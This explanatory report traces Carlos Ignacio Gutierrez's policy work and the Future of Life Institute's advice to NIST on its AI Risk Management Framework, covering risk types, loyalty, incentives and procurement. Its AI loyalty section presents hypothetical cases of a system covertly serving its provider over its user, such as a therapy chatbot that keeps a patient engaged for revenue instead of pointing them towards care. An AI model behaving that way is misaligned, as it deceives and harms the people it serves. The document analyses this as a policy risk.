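# Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and the Future of Life Institute's advice on US federal AI policy

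## Who Gutierrez is and which documents record his US policy work

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez is a technology policy researcher who studies how law and voluntary rules apply to artificial intelligence (AI). In the early 2020s he worked at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, and helped it advise the US government. Most of that advice concerned the AI Risk Management Framework (the Framework), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes standards, published version 1.0 in January 2023 after about eighteen months of public consultation.

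Identifying Gutierrez's own arguments takes some care because advocacy groups usually write to governments in the organization's name. He signed one of FLI's papers to NIST, and several more list his email address. Other papers carry colleagues' names or no name.

### From public policy to AI governance

Gutierrez trained in public policy. RegHorizon's short biography, *Dr. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*, lists a bachelor's degree in finance and political science from the University of Notre Dame, a master's in development administration and planning from University College London, and a doctorate in public policy analysis from the Pardee RAND Graduate School, part of the US research organisation RAND. He then became a fellow in AI governance at Arizona State University's law school.

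At Arizona State, he worked with the legal scholar Gary Marchant on a catalogue of voluntary rules for AI. Carnegie Council's *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* lists a July 2021 podcast in which they discussed this research. Gutierrez was also vice-chair of an AI policy committee at IEEE, the professional association for electrical engineers. Brookings' *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* lists him as a guest author for the Washington think tank during his fellowship.

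His biographies give no date for his move to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), but by 25 January 2022 he had signed a letter to NIST as FLI's AI policy researcher. His FLI staff page, *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*, divides his work into two areas. One is the effect of AI on enforceable law, where he had published a systematic review of gaps in US regulation. The other is the design of voluntary programmes, where he had published a database of more than 600 of them. By March 2023 FLI was calling him its UN representative. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists him in its profile *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* as a member of its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability.

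FLI now describes him in the past tense but gives no leaving date. SXSW London's speaker biography, *Carlos Ignacio Guiterrez*, suggests he later moved to Google, as policy lead for Google Labs and for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The heading misspells his surname, but the biography credits him with the same 600-programme database and the same kind of review of US law, so this is almost certainly the same person. The biography is undated, so it doesn't show what year he moved.

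Gutierrez's employer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had a public agenda before he arrived. In its first set of comments on the Framework, *Response to the request for Information*, FLI described itself as an independent nonprofit and cited the Asilomar AI Principles, norms for AI development that came out of a workshop it organised in 2017. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed them. FLI was also the civil society "champion", alongside the governments of France and Finland, for the AI recommendations in a UN plan on digital cooperation.

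In its January 2022 letter to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2022) said that one of its objectives was to draw attention to low-probability, high-consequence AI risks. Anyone writing to NIST for FLI would have raised these risks, whatever their own research was about, so a mention of them in a paper with Gutierrez's address on it is weak evidence of his personal priorities.

### What NIST can do, and why Congress asked it to

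NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and dates from the start of the twentieth century. Its standards and measurement systems cover subjects from atomic clocks to nanomaterials. Elham Tabassi, the computer vision researcher who led work on the Framework, stressed repeatedly that NIST does not regulate in Science|Business' *How the US plans to manage artificial intelligence* (2022), a news report on the first draft. NIST did not know which companies would use the guide or how closely they would follow it, and she said "we don't have any leverage on that". She also did not think it was NIST's job to say what level of risk is acceptable. Developers would weigh risks against benefits themselves, and NIST would help them make informed decisions.

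The Framework is modest partly because Congress asked for a voluntary one. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, the annual defence policy law, told NIST to write it, and that instruction is now in the U.S. Code under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. NIST had two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Comments from FLI or anyone else therefore could not have persuaded NIST to make it compulsory.

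Congress required NIST to identify standards, guidelines and methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing whether a system is trustworthy, and mitigating its risks. NIST also had to supply case studies, incorporate industry best practice, align with international standards where appropriate, and avoid requiring any particular product or service. It had to set common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as safety, privacy, fairness and explainability. The list of aspects ends with "other properties", so commenters could propose additions. FLI's proposals included "AI loyalty", the degree to which a system serves its user's interests and discloses when those interests conflict with its provider's.

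When NIST (2021) opened the consultation, it gave two reasons why the government wanted such a guide. Officials argued that AI has to be trustworthy before society can get its full benefit, and Don Graves, then deputy commerce secretary, said the Framework could affect whether new AI technologies were competitive in the market. The second reason helps explain the tone of the consultation, since NIST was asking companies to cooperate and hoped that a consensus process would encourage wide adoption.

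### From a request for information to version 1.0

In a request for information, an agency invites comments from anyone before it drafts a document or rule. NIST issued this one on 29 July 2021 and later moved the deadline from 19 August to 15 September. It promised only that the responses would help it draft the guide.

NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) sets out the rounds that followed. NIST summarised the responses before a workshop in October 2021. On 13 December it issued a concept paper, an outline that it said drew on both the responses and the workshop. Comments on the outline informed the first full draft, which the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) dates to 17 March 2022. A second workshop took place at the end of that month, and NIST said it would use feedback received by 29 April in the next draft. Comments on the second draft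 were due by 29 September 2022, according to Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), and another workshop took place in October. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a little over three weeks after the two-year mark, together with a "playbook" of practical guidance.

FLI was one of many participants in this process. Google, IBM, Adobe and Microsoft also sent recommendations or took part in workshops, as did other groups worried about catastrophic risk. If a later draft contains a phrase that FLI wanted, another participant may well have asked for it too.

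The 2023 text is still the current version, though it may not be for long. NIST added a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024, and the project's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, now lists version 1.0 as under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note above the online text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's general page on the subject is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Legal definitions are unchanged for now.

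### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call a document like the Framework soft law. The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a paper for a UN consultation, quotes a definition by Marchant and his colleague Brad Allenby, who describe soft law as arrangements that "create substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable" by government. Soft law includes guidelines, voluntary standards and principles, such as the Asilomar principles. Hard law is legislation and regulation that government can enforce. A company has to comply with a jurisdiction's hard law to sell its system there.

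The Future of Life Institute's *Lessons from the NIST AI RMF for the EU AI Act* (2022) contrasted NIST's framework with the European Union's AI Act when both were still drafts. Article 9 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, but lets them design it themselves within its conditions. NIST's framework offers a ready-made structure for any AI system, high-risk or not, with four functions: map (identify risks in their context), measure (assess and track them), manage (prioritise and act on them) and govern (build an organisation that does all this routinely). The framework is voluntary, so NIST has to rely on companies' self-interest to get them to use it.

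Gutierrez himself made a similar point to Science|Business in May 2022. He said companies adopt soft law when they know that hard law is coming, or will come if they don't behave. He saw no federal legislation on the way, so NIST was left hoping that companies would find the Framework useful for showing the market that they are responsible. He added that using it might limit the damages a court awards if someone sues over a faulty system.

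The two kinds of law are less separate than their definitions suggest, because a voluntary text can gain legal weight after NIST has finished it. NIST's earlier cybersecurity guidelines became formal requirements inside federal agencies and then spread to private companies. Faegre Drinker pointed to a 2017 cybersecurity regulation for New York's financial sector as an example of a binding rule based on a NIST framework. Something similar is now happening with AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures that point developers towards the Framework or towards ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This potential for legal weight gave FLI a reason to care about the Framework's wording.

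### His name on the papers

The strongest evidence of what Gutierrez thinks is his own research, namely the database he published with Marchant, a 2021 paper on why organisations follow soft law, and the review of US law. His remarks to Science|Business are the next strongest evidence because a reporter quoted him by name, although he was speaking as an FLI employee.

Among FLI's submissions to NIST, the letter of 25 January 2022 on the concept paper has the strongest link to Gutierrez. He was the contact for questions and signed it with three colleagues, Anthony Aguirre (vice president and head of policy), Jared Brown (director for US and international policy) and Richard Mallah (director of AI projects). His signature shows that he endorsed the letter, but not who wrote which part. Aguirre and Brown held more senior policy posts, so Gutierrez may not have drafted all of it.

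FLI signed its comments on the first draft of NIST's AI RMF as an organization and listed Gutierrez as the contact. The comments are undated, but NIST's timetable places them between 17 March and 29 April 2022. The April 2022 paper on the EU AI Act, which FLI wrote as input for the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, has his email address and no named author. The same is true of FLI's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023), a short welcome to version 1.0, which FLI's online catalogue credits to the institute itself. As the contact, Gutierrez probably worked on these texts and could certainly answer for them, but they are weak evidence of his personal opinions.

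FLI promoted AI loyalty to NIST from 2021 onwards, but the idea comes from work by Aguirre and three co-authors, so the submissions alone are weak evidence that Gutierrez held this view. In the interview, however, he defended loyalty himself, complaining that many systems are not open about "whose incentives they're aligned with". The same article has no comment from him on catastrophic risk. On that subject the reporter quoted the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. That may only reflect the reporter's choice, but the interview can't be used to attribute FLI's views on catastrophe to him.

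The Future of Life Institute's 2021 response to the request for information names Brown as the contact, as does the spreadsheet version that NIST had asked for. But one of the ten comments relies on Gutierrez's paper about incentives, and another recommends the Arizona State database. The institute was therefore using his research in its advice before his name appeared on that advice, and possibly before he joined the staff.

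Later papers give less evidence of Gutierrez's involvement. FLI's April 2023 policy brief on audits, liability and federal oversight names no individual author. The Future of Life Institute's (2024) comment on NIST's duties under a presidential order on AI gives another employee's address, and the institute's 2025 submission also names other staff.

| Date | FLI paper | Names on it | Link to Gutierrez |
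|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Response to the request for information | Brown, as contact | Cites his research |
| January 2022 | Letter on the concept paper | Aguirre, Brown, Gutierrez, Mallah | Signatory and contact |
| March–April 2022 | Comments on the first draft | Gutierrez, as contact | Contact |
| April 2022 | Lessons for the EU AI Act | None | His email address |
| January 2023 | Statement on version 1.0 | None | His email address |
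| March 2023 | Submission to the UN | Gutierrez, as contact | Contact and UN representative |
| April 2023 | Policy brief on audits, liability and oversight | No individual author | None shown |
| 2024 and 2025 | Later US submissions | Other staff | None shown |

The list may be incomplete. Two searches found no FLI comments on the second draft of the Framework, but they did not separately cover filings with the White House science office, the Commerce Department, Congress or IEEE-USA, the US policy arm of the engineering association IEEE. Those filings could include testimony or comments under Gutierrez's name.

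In the following sections, "FLI argued" refers to papers the institute issued as a body, regardless of who was listed as the contact, and "Gutierrez argued" refers only to his own publications and quoted remarks. The January 2022 letter is harder to classify because Gutierrez signed it, but the argument was FLI's.

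## What FLI told NIST about AI risk, and what NIST adopted

FLI wrote to NIST at three stages of the consultation. In 2021, before NIST had drafted anything, FLI sent ten broad comments. In January 2022, in a letter Gutierrez signed, it commented line by line on the concept paper and proposed that NIST treat some kinds of AI as unacceptable. In spring 2022, commenting on the first draft, FLI described six ways small or unlikely harms can build up and asked NIST to restore a passage on catastrophic risk. Many of the arguments recur, so this section groups them by subject rather than by date.

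### Risks that look small in each case

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A risk estimate therefore depends on what counts as an event. A company that looks at one user on one day may find almost no risk in a product that does a lot of harm across all its users over ten years.

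The Future of Life Institute called this aggregate risk and gave two examples in 2021. Self-driving cars might fail disastrously in rare conditions that are hard to reproduce in training, and with enough cars on the road those conditions will occur. Social media algorithms might polarise or radicalise only a small share of users, say 0.1%, and still affect society as a whole.

On a hypothetical platform with 200 million users, 0.1% of users is 200,000 people. Risk also builds up over time. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

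In its comments on the first draft, the Future of Life Institute asked for red teams (people who deliberately look for ways a system can fail) to check for six types of risk, singly and in combination. The examples below are not FLI's.

| Type | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms add up to a major one | A tutoring program slightly weakens students' writing each term |
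| Accrued | A severe event is unlikely this year but fairly likely over several years | The 1%-a-year disaster above |
| Correlation | Many users or copies act alike, which causes trouble that tests of one copy miss | Thousands of trading programs sell at the same moment |
| Latent | Harm appears only after release, when conditions, uses or capabilities change | A medical model misreads the symptoms of a new disease |
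| Compounding | Harm appears only when something else goes wrong too | A monitoring system misses a leak while the backup sensor is broken |
| Adversarial | Someone searches for inputs that make the system do harm | A fraudster varies loan applications until a model approves one |

Correlated failures are easy to miss in ordinary testing. If 1,000 copies of a system each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one copy fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. Testing a single copy gives the same 0.1% in both cases. But if all the copies share one flaw, there is a 0.1% chance each day that all 1,000 fail together.

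The main objections concern cost and measurement. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, argued in *ITI Response to National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* (2022) that applying the Framework to every AI system would be burdensome and that organisations should choose which ones to cover. It also pointed out that some risks can only be described in words or rough grades. FLI's 0.1% was hypothetical, and a real figure would require a platform to work out which users would have become radicalised anyway. This difficulty is a good reason to distrust precise totals, but organisations should still look for the risks.

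NIST did not adopt the six types. In version 1.0 it warns that some risks may be latent and grow as systems change, but it had written nearly the same thing in the first draft, before FLI proposed its list. NIST also acknowledges in version 1.0 that AI risks can extend beyond one organisation and affect society, but it gives no method for adding them up.

### Systems with no single use

Risk assessment usually starts with what a product is for. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that this doesn't work well for general-purpose AI systems, which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies may build on. The original developers can't list every use in advance, especially if they release the system openly. FLI wanted a risk calculation that could go ahead without a known use, though it didn't ask NIST to ignore uses. The EU's draft AI Act, by contrast, relied heavily on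 a system's use to decide whether it was high-risk.

FLI proposed that NIST add generality to its characteristics of trustworthy AI and measure where each system falls between narrow and general. The measurement would consider abilities such as learning from few or no examples, working across several kinds of data, planning and self-improvement. More general systems would get more testing. FLI also asked for red-teaming of unexpected uses and for guidance on "knowledge limits", NIST's term for a system's ability to identify cases it was not designed for or cannot answer reliably. In January 2022 FLI proposed line edits, such as making "domain" and "use" plural and counting a system's ability to run autonomously as a source of risk.

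But harm depends on context. The same language model poses different risks when it drafts advertisements and when it advises on drug doses. In version 1.0, NIST kept its focus on use, asking organisations to document a system's intended purposes and specify its targeted scope. Generality also fits awkwardly among characteristics such as safety and fairness, because being more general doesn't make a system more trustworthy. FLI's reasoning better supports using generality to decide how much testing a system needs.

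NIST partly adopted FLI's request on knowledge limits. It says organisations should document these limits and show that a system can fail safely when someone uses it beyond them. NIST also tells organisations to monitor the pre-trained models they build on, and warns that failures in large pre-trained models are hard to predict. It left out generality as a characteristic and did not mention red-teaming. Version 1.0 does include "generalizability", but this means performing consistently in varied circumstances, which a narrow system can also do. Like FLI, the Information Technology Industry Council wanted more attention to unintended uses.

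### Unacceptable risk and when to stop

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked NIST to recognise a class of AI systems and development practices that are unacceptable however a company tries to reduce their risks. It took the idea from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had described systems that might need extra safety measures or a partial or complete ban. FLI was concerned about physical and cyber weapons, AI-powered viruses and hacking tools, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. In 2021 FLI had asked only for strict controls on recursive self-improvement.

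FLI also wanted clear guidance on when to stop developing a system or decide not to deploy it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) had already listed stopping as a possible outcome of the map function, so FLI was asking NIST to add criteria for that decision.

NIST is not a regulator, as FLI acknowledged in the letter, and it lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance (how much risk to accept in pursuit of a goal). The Information Technology Industry Council wanted criteria for judging risk but said it was not asking NIST to put particular uses in a "high-risk" category. A list of banned technologies could also include tools with legitimate uses, since security teams use hacking tools to test their own networks. In the spring, FLI argued that NIST could still create a stigma around unacceptable systems. That is a sensible way to use soft law, but FLI gave no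 evidence that NIST's disapproval would deter a developer.

NIST included no prohibited class in version 1.0, but it wrote that some levels of risk are unacceptable, for example when serious harm is happening or about to happen, or when the danger is catastrophic. In those cases, work on the system and its release "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". This is stronger than the first draft, in which NIST said only that unacceptable risks raise the question of whether to build a system at all.

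NIST's version is still much weaker than what FLI wanted. The halt ends once the organisation can manage the risk, whereas the class FLI proposed would have stayed unacceptable regardless of mitigation. NIST also sets no threshold for a catastrophic risk, so a company could follow the Framework and never conclude that it had to stop.

### Weighing benefits against harms

NIST's concept paper defined risk broadly enough to include good outcomes, sometimes called "upside risk". The Future of Life Institute saw some value in this but worried that commercial pressure would lead companies to document benefits more thoroughly than harms. It asked NIST to have companies record how they weighed the two. In its comments on the first draft, it added that companies should not offset benefits and harms against each other.

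For example, suppose one system produces benefits worth 10 and harms worth 1, and another produces benefits worth 100 and harms worth 91. Both have a net benefit of 9, so the net figure doesn't show that the second does 91 times as much harm, possibly to people who get none of the benefit.

Any decision to launch a product still involves comparing benefits with harms, so a ban on netting can't rule out comparison. It is more workable to read it as a requirement to keep both figures visible. In version 1.0, NIST goes some way towards this by asking organisations to document potential benefits and potential costs under separate headings, and to document the risk that remains after mitigation. It does not warn against netting or specifically ask for a record of how benefits and harms were weighed. Documentation in general had industry support, and the Information Technology Industry Council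 wanted NIST to count it among the technical characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### AI loyalty

In all three submissions, FLI proposed AI loyalty, the idea that a system should serve its user and disclose conflicts of interest. In January 2022, FLI defined disloyalty as a mismatch between the interests a system appears to serve and those it actually serves. The mismatch could result from a technical failure or from the system serving someone else, such as the company that supplies it.

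FLI's most persuasive case concerned AI therapists, doctors and lawyers. Their human counterparts have fiduciary duties to act in the interests of the people they serve. FLI argued that without some account of loyalty, nothing would stop AI systems in these roles from breaching such duties. A hypothetical example is a free therapy chatbot whose owner earns money from the time people spend on it. The chatbot could be accurate, secure and unbiased, and still keep a patient talking when the patient would be better off seeing a doctor. FLI thought transparency came closest to covering this problem but was not enough.

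Loyalty is harder to define when several people have a stake in a system. A hospital may buy it, a doctor may operate it and a patient may live with the results. Complete loyalty can also be harmful, since a system completely loyal to a fraudster would help with the fraud. The Future of Life Institute partly anticipated these problems in 2021, when it suggested that loyalty could come in degrees, extend to several parties or include social rules such as respect for human rights law. These qualifications make the idea more plausible but harder to test, because an assessor would have to know how loyal the system should be to each party.

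NIST left loyalty out of version 1.0. It asks organisations to document users' expectations, and it defines transparency as making information available to people who interact with a system, whether or not they know it. FLI had wanted users always to know when an AI system was in use. NIST mentions conflicts of interest only in testing, where independent review can reduce them, and has no rule for conflicts between a provider and a user.

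### Incidents, whistleblowers and unsettled science

In its 2021 response, FLI also suggested that NIST consider a confidential, anonymised database of harms and near misses, so that companies could report problems without damaging their reputations. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, had already begun a public one. With a confidential database, customers and affected people would not learn which products had failed. NIST created no database in version 1.0, but it went further towards openness than FLI by asking organisations to share information about incidents and to tell affected communities about them.

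FLI wanted employees to have a way to report risks that their superiors disregard, such as an internal ombudsman or whistleblower protection. NIST's guide recommends clear lines of communication inside the organisation and ways for users and affected communities to report problems, but it doesn't specifically provide for an employee whose manager ignores a warning. Because the guide is voluntary, it can't stop a company from firing a whistleblower, but it could have recommended an ombudsman.

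FLI and industry gave NIST different advice on unsettled science. NIST had said in 2021 that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" to include in the first version. FLI was "alarmed" by this, because researchers often identify a problem before they can say how likely it is or how to fix it. One example was underspecification, where models that do equally well in testing behave differently in real use. FLI asked NIST to tell developers about such risks even if it could say only that they needed more research, much as the US Food and Drug Administration issues safety alerts.

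The Information Technology Industry Council had the opposite concern, arguing that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology, and that being unable to measure a risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". NIST used a similar sentence in version 1.0, but wrote that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is "either a high or low" one. Version 1.0 also asks organisations to document risks they can't measure and to consider ways of tracking them. That covers part of FLI's request, but NIST did not adopt the alerts or the separate commitment to communicating new research that FLI had proposed.

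### The passage NIST borrowed and then cut

The clearest evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) influenced NIST is in NIST's concept paper of December 2021. FLI had described the challenge of evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", and NIST used the same wording. NIST also repeated FLI's call to manage "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems" and to ensure the alignment of increasingly powerful AI, meaning that such systems pursue the goals people intend. NIST dropped FLI's reference to existential risks and added "costly outcomes", but otherwise changed little, so it almost certainly worked from FLI's text. In its January letter, FLI thanked NIST for including the passage but did not mention the resemblance.

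NIST removed the passage from the first draft, and FLI was one of several groups that asked for it back. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) made the request on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), a group affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, also made it in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, and suggested that NIST might paste in the whole passage. Both groups pointed out that NIST's guide to risk assessment already had a "catastrophic" level of harm, which weakens any objection that the subject was outside NIST's remit.

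Others had made broader requests. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had asked NIST in the first round to account for risks to society. In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, Chaudhari cited COVID-19 as a warning against ignoring unlikely events. The arguments were not entirely independent, since Barrett and colleagues supported their case with a remark that FLI's Richard Mallah had made at a NIST workshop.

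NIST never restored the passage. In the second draft, it turned FLI's four descriptions into a neutral scale on which effects can be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact. Version 1.0 keeps that scale, so words that FLI had used to single out one kind of risk now cover every kind. NIST did bring back the word "catastrophic", in the sentence about ceasing development, but many groups had asked for it, so FLI can't take sole credit. Schuett and Anderljung wanted alignment of advanced AI to be a guiding principle, but version 1.0 refers only to aligning decisions about AI with "intended aim and values".

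The final text also matches some industry requests. The Information Technology Industry Council had asked NIST to distinguish systems that interact with people from those that don't, and version 1.0 allows for different priorities in the two cases.

Some researchers wrote the missing guidance. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) offers a scale for rating the size of an impact, for use with the Framework's map function. The scale closely follows NIST's older one but adds factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

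### The Framework since 2023

While NIST revises version 1.0, its main additions have been profiles, which apply the Framework to a particular setting or technology. The 2024 profile on generative AI comes closest to FLI's request on general-purpose systems, because NIST organised it around a type of technology instead of a single use. In version 1.0, NIST had already named large language models as a possible subject for such a profile. In April 2026 it published a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

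In its revision, NIST must also follow the White House's 2025 instruction to remove references to certain subjects. NIST lists three, of which only diversity, equity and inclusion appears by name in version 1.0, mainly in the govern function. The instruction does not cover the sentence on catastrophic risk, so NIST could keep it.

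## What his studies of voluntary rules found, and how they shaped the advice

The Framework has an effect only if organisations choose to use it. At Arizona State University, Gutierrez studied why they might, and he and Gary Marchant collected hundreds of voluntary AI rules. FLI drew on that research when it told NIST how to get the Framework adopted.

### A database of 634 programmes

Gutierrez and Marchant used a scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists in a field without measuring how well it works. They included a document if it met their definition of soft law, dealt with governing or managing AI, and came out by the end of 2019. The search found 634 programmes, the earliest from 2001. They explained in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that they labelled the programmes with up to 107 variables and themes. *Soft law 2.0*, a post by the project team on the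 OECD's AI website, breaks these down into 14 variables and 93 themes and sub-themes.

About 90% of the programmes date from 2017 to 2019, and the public sector created 36% of them. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant wrote that he was surprised by how many came from governments, since people usually associate soft law with companies and nonprofits. So a voluntary guide from a government agency, like the Framework, was not unusual. But most programmes were less detailed in form than a technical standard. Principles, recommendations and strategies made up 79%, while only 60 programmes were standards and 16 were certification or similar voluntary schemes.

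The most important finding for the later advice is that only about 30% of the programmes publicly mention any way of enforcing or implementing them. Gutierrez and Marchant sorted these mechanisms by whether they rely on the organisation's own resources (internal) or on third parties (external), and by whether they are actions (levers) or the people who carry them out (roles).

| | Internal | External |
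|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, procedures, commitments, indicators, a budget | Checks by third parties, influence over suppliers and other partners |
| Roles | Champions, dedicated units, committees, commitment from senior executives | Outside committees |

For example, a hospital that promises to use AI fairly could train its doctors (an internal lever), put a manager in charge (an internal role), hire an auditor (an external lever) or appoint a panel of outsiders to supervise it (an external role).

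The 30% figure describes documents, so it is weak evidence of behaviour. A company might publish the names of its ethics committee members but ignore their advice, or enforce its principles strictly without publishing how. The count also gives one company's internal guidelines the same weight as the OECD's AI principles. The sample ends in 2019, so it predates the spread of general-purpose systems and the Framework.

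Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed that the Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours limited government, paid for the Arizona State project behind a special journal issue on AI soft law. Such a sponsor might welcome research on alternatives to regulation, but the finding that some 70% of programmes publish no means of enforcement is hardly favourable to them.

### Why organisations follow rules that nobody enforces

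In *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*, Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020) had already examined what helped organisations put soft law into practice in environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences. Gutierrez then wrote his 2021 paper on incentives for AI soft law, which the Future of Life Institute summarised for NIST as three reasons why organisations comply.

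One is fear of hard law, because governments can use soft law to warn that it may follow. Another is the hope of preventing hard law altogether. Video game publishers, for instance, created their own age-rating system to avoid government regulation. The last is some tangible benefit from following the rules. Marchant's example is stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in the top journals have to show that they followed agreed standards, even though no government enforces this.

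By this account, NIST could rely only on companies' self-interest to get them to follow the Framework. If companies shared Gutierrez's view that no federal AI legislation was coming, a warning from NIST would have little effect, and they would see little legislation to forestall.

Gutierrez and his colleagues proposed building incentives and mechanisms for enforcement into a programme from the start, an approach they called "Soft Law 2.0". Gutierrez (2021) argued in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* that an organisation must be convinced that enforcement is in its interests before it creates the mechanisms to carry it out. The team warned that without both incentives and mechanisms, a programme may never be implemented, or the public may see it as "ethic-washing", a show of ethics with nothing behind it. Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) presented the idea in *Soft Law 2.0*, a law journal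 article, as "an agile and effective governance approach".

The claim that it is effective is still a hypothesis. In the OECD post, the team acknowledged that finding the best combination of incentives and mechanisms would take more experiments and research. The database shows what organisations have tried, which can help someone design such an experiment, but it does not record which programmes people followed.

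### Governments as customers

Gutierrez examined procurement as a possible incentive in his 2022 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*. He found the word "procurement" in 44 of the 634 programmes, about 7%, and compiled 86 statements on how organisations should buy AI.

In 72% of the statements, governments or alliances of governments were advising bodies within their own sphere of influence. Another 22% addressed outsiders, and 6% addressed both.

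Gutierrez also sorted the statements by purpose:

- 66% aimed to improve the purchasing process. The UK government and the World Economic Forum, for example, told agencies to keep testing an AI tool throughout its life.
- 30% called for new or better soft law on procurement.
- 27% aimed to protect people's rights.
- 17% aimed to speed up the development of technology, often to help domestic industry.

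The figures add up to 140% because a statement could have two purposes.

He concluded that governments, as large customers, can design incentives for companies to use AI responsibly. This is plausible, since a supplier that wants a contract has a reason to meet its conditions. His data support the idea that governments were interested in procurement, but he counted what they wrote about buying AI and didn't study whether suppliers changed anything in response.

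### How the research entered FLI's advice

In its 2021 response, FLI used the incentives paper to urge NIST to study what motivates organisations. It also recommended the database, but instead of reasons it gave only a link to a different database, on AI incidents, apparently pasted there by mistake.

FLI also asked NIST to specify who in an organisation should be responsible for implementing the Framework, monitoring long-term safety risks, auditing, and reporting risks to outsiders. This resembles the "roles" in Gutierrez's scheme, although FLI based the request on an OECD principle about accountability.

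The influence is much easier to see in January 2023, when the Future of Life Institute welcomed version 1.0. FLI wrote that in a perfect world organisations would look for AI risks out of concern for others, but that in reality they need incentives. It proposed four:

- Prestigious AI conferences could require compliance with the Framework from anyone submitting a paper.
- Insurers could offer better coverage to organisations that evaluate their AI risks with the Framework or something similar.
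- Local, state and federal governments could give priority to AI suppliers that demonstrate compliance.
- Consumers could come to favour organisations that publicly commit resources to the process.

All four reward compliance, which by Gutierrez's account was the only incentive NIST could offer. The OECD post had already suggested insurance, publication in leading journals and reputation, and his 2022 essay was about procurement. He was the contact for the statement, so he probably supplied the list.

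FLI weakened one of the ideas. In the OECD post, the team wanted independent certification, rankings, labels or monitoring to back up a company's reputation. FLI's version would reward companies for publicly saying they devote resources to the Framework, which is close to the empty display the team had warned about.

### Federal purchasing rules

Of the four incentives, procurement has come closest to happening. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI in March 2024 and another on buying AI that September. The Trump administration replaced both on 3 April 2025. The office's current purchasing rules, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), apply to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025 and exempt national security purchases, according to JD Supra's *White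 House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

The change of administration made less difference than one might expect. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found that the new general memorandum gave less priority to bias and equity but kept much of the old structure. Agencies must still follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that significantly affect people's rights, health or access to government services, and must stop using a system that falls short. Contracts for these systems have to ensure compliance with the same practices. (Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she has some stake in its legacy.)

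This supports Gutierrez's view that governments can use their buying power to set conditions. But the conditions come from the White House's list of practices, whereas FLI wanted governments to favour suppliers that follow NIST's Framework. The law firm Taft's *Office of Management and Budget Release AI Procurement and Acquisition* says only that vendors "may benefit" from checking their work against standards such as the Framework.

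FLI probably doesn't deserve credit for the purchasing rules either. Friedler and Selbst trace the general memoranda to laws that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022, a presidential order, and a decade of work on AI's harms to civil rights.

### Legal defences in Colorado and Texas

FLI left legal protection off its list in 2023, although Gutierrez had suggested a year earlier that using the Framework might limit the damages a court awards. State legislatures have since tried a stronger version of this idea, the affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability even when the accusation is true.

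Colorado went furthest, with a 2024 AI Act that it later repealed and replaced. The act required deployers, the organisations that use AI systems for important decisions about people, to run a risk management programme. Fryc explains that the programme had to align with the Framework, ISO 42001 or another recognised standard, and that the act also offered an affirmative defence to companies that complied with one. Deployers could use a programme consistent with the Framework to show that they had taken reasonable care, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

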